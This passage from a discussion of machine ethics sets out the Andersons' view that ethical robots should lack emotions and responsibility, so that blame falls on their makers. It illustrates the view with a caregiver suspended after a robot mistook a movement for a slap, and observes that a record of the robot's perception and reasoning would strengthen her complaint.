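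Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who want ethical robots to have no emotions, also see it as an advantage that such robots can't be responsible. They don't want a machine to be able to choose to act unethically, and they want its designers and builders to be blamed for its mistakes. On their view, the suspended caregiver should take her complaint to the manufacturer. Her complaint would be much more likely to succeed if the robot had kept a record of what it saw and why it took the movement for a slap.
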